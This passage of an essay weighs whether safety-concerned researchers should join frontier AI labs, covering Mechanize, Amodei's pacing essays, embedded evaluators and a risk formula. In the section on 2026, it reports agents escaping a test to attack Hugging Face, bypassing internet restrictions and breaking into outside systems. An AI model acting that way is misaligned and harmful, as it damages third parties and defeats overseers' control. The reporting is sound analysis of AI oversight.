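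Another participant argued for joining, because if a worried person turns the job down, somebody less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will look just as respectable. Colleagues also influence one another, so if many employees are worried, others at the company may come to share their concern. This participant even favoured jobs in capabilities research, because managers find it easier to dismiss a warning from a safety specialist than from one of their engineers.

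Ellen replied that worried people should think about the decision as a community. One refusal changes little, but if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these companies, hundreds of people might stay away and the companies would lose an endorsement. Ellen is right that a community's decision differs from an individual's, because an employer can easily replace one researcher but would struggle to replace most of the people who know how to test a model for deception. The participant's argument also weakens the case for accepting the job, since a researcher who is easy to replace adds little to safety by taking it.

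Events in 2026 partly support both of them. Worried insiders at Anthropic and elsewhere have warned the public while keeping their jobs, and more than a thousand employees asked for the means to slow AI down. But in October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear limits the influence the participant hoped insiders would have, whoever is right about the dismissals.

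### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Safety funding can also train people who then work on capabilities. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, received most of its early money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is "the full automation of the economy". Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office tasks and receive rewards for completing them. Developers need these environments for reinforcement learning.

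Oliver Habryka took this as roughly confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work. The founders had spent years studying what limits AI progress, and they started a business to remove one of those limits. They did not think they were betraying a cause, because they doubted that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, expected automation to make people much richer, and argued that it would come whatever any one company did.

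Mechanize shows that grants meant to help the world prepare for AI can pay for expertise that speeds up its development. But it is one company, and nobody has published a count of the people who have moved from safety groups to capabilities work. Some have gone the other way, including Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both left OpenAI before founding independent safety organisations.

### Would others have built it anyway?

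Defenders of the companies say powerful AI was coming regardless. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and Meta and DeepSeek later built strong models, though neither was founded to make AI safe. The argument is stronger for Anthropic than for the two older companies. By the time Anthropic released Claude, ChatGPT had already drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, and somebody would have financed more competitors. But another strong competitor makes it riskier for the rest to slow down.

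They also say that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those early models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

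If he is right, a month of preparation is far more useful today than it was in 2023. That excuses some earlier acceleration but makes any acceleration today more harmful. His comparison also counts somewhat against the claim in *Core Views* that safety researchers already needed models near the frontier, because by his account those models were not much use for studying the worst dangers. Researchers could perhaps have waited and asked other companies for access, though they would have depended on those companies' goodwill, which has turned out to be limited.

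Amodei's main defence is that a careful company raises the industry's standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes one way this works. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's scaling policy, though OpenAI had already been working on similar ideas.

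He concedes "a real tension" in this strategy. A company has more influence on its rivals if it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that a company can still raise standards from behind, though less powerfully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic's rivals copy both its safety practices and its speed, and that the practices are far too weak to make up for the speed.

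### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. It paused training of its most capable models in September, after another agent bypassed a restriction on internet access. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were longer than many critics would have predicted, but the companies began them after dangerous incidents, not because a rule set in advance required them.

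Amodei's September essay went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons included the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) noted that Anthropic and its competitors went on to announce more powerful models that autumn.

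On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The table draws on summaries in Punto Informatico, Freedom Bunker and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

| What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done voluntarily |
|---|---|
| A wait, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a new model helps to build a stronger one | A wait of 14 days, with safety work exempt |
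| Outside evaluators inside each leading company | Access for six METR researchers since mid-October |
| Independent tests, with government power to block a model | A hold on new frontier releases until it can detect misuse better |
| Safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further | A delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model |

The delay moved the start of training from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it would wait more than a month to protect the model from theft. Slowing the industry may therefore not have been the main reason for the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay. Investors do not seem to have thought the wait would hurt the company much.

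METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that can be compared with the delay. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks, and the results appeared on 5 November. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI itself, but cautioned that the change might apply only to well-specified tasks.

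At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about 47 more weeks of progress than it used to. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress at Anthropic, it would cancel only about 11 of those extra weeks. The true figure is smaller, because research and work on existing models continue during the delay. Anthropic, which is calling for a slower pace, has therefore sped up much more than it has held back. This doesn't show that it sped up its rivals, which were also using AI to do research.

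According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that these details "could accelerate other AI developers". Interpretability researchers have the same worry about publication, and Anthropic's may well be sincere. The company also has trade secrets to protect, and outsiders can't check which motive mattered more. Still, without Anthropic's consent, the public would not have learned of the speed-up from an independent source.

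### A test of the race to the top

Access for outside evaluators is the best recent test of Amodei's theory that one company's good example spreads to others. On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". No law required either company to make its promise, so the theory worked in this case.

The details came later and were less impressive. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first partner was the consultancy Accenture and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 researchers and other specialists had just signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026),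 under which companies should choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them.

Both companies were also still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, although Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings without it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened within days. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access.

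OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six, for example, has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

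Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Safety practices can evidently spread from one company to another, but they may weaken as they spread. A law could set minimum terms, which is one reason Amodei now asks for one.

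In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that Amodei should have so much influence over those terms. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit would help whoever is ahead when it starts. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write it, even if the limit is a good idea.

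### What would settle the question?

The test is the same as for a single safety method. The risk the companies removed, s, must be greater than r × t, the value of a month's preparation multiplied by the number of months lost. If r is 0.2 percentage points and the three companies together brought those systems forward by two years, they would need to have removed more than 4.8 percentage points of extinction risk. If Anthropic alone brought them forward by two months, it would need to have removed more than 0.4 points. These numbers are invented, and a higher r for recent months would raise both thresholds.

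Estimating t would require knowing how Google, Microsoft and Meta would have behaved without these rivals. Their internal plans from before and after the release of ChatGPT or a major Claude model would show whether they changed budgets and launch dates in response. Lawsuits may eventually make such documents public, as one did with Altman's email to Musk. The gap between Anthropic's best model and the next company's is a poor substitute for these documents, because the follower has often learned from the leader and may also have hurried to catch up.

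Estimating s is even harder. It requires judging which safety discoveries researchers would have made elsewhere, and whether governments and rivals would have adopted testing and risk reports without an example to copy. Much of the benefit that Anthropic's defenders expect also depends on whether the company would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, a decision it has not yet had to make. Amodei writes that in that case "we would stop". Mowshowitz could find no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise that it had reached that point, and since February its scaling policy has not committed it to stopping alone.
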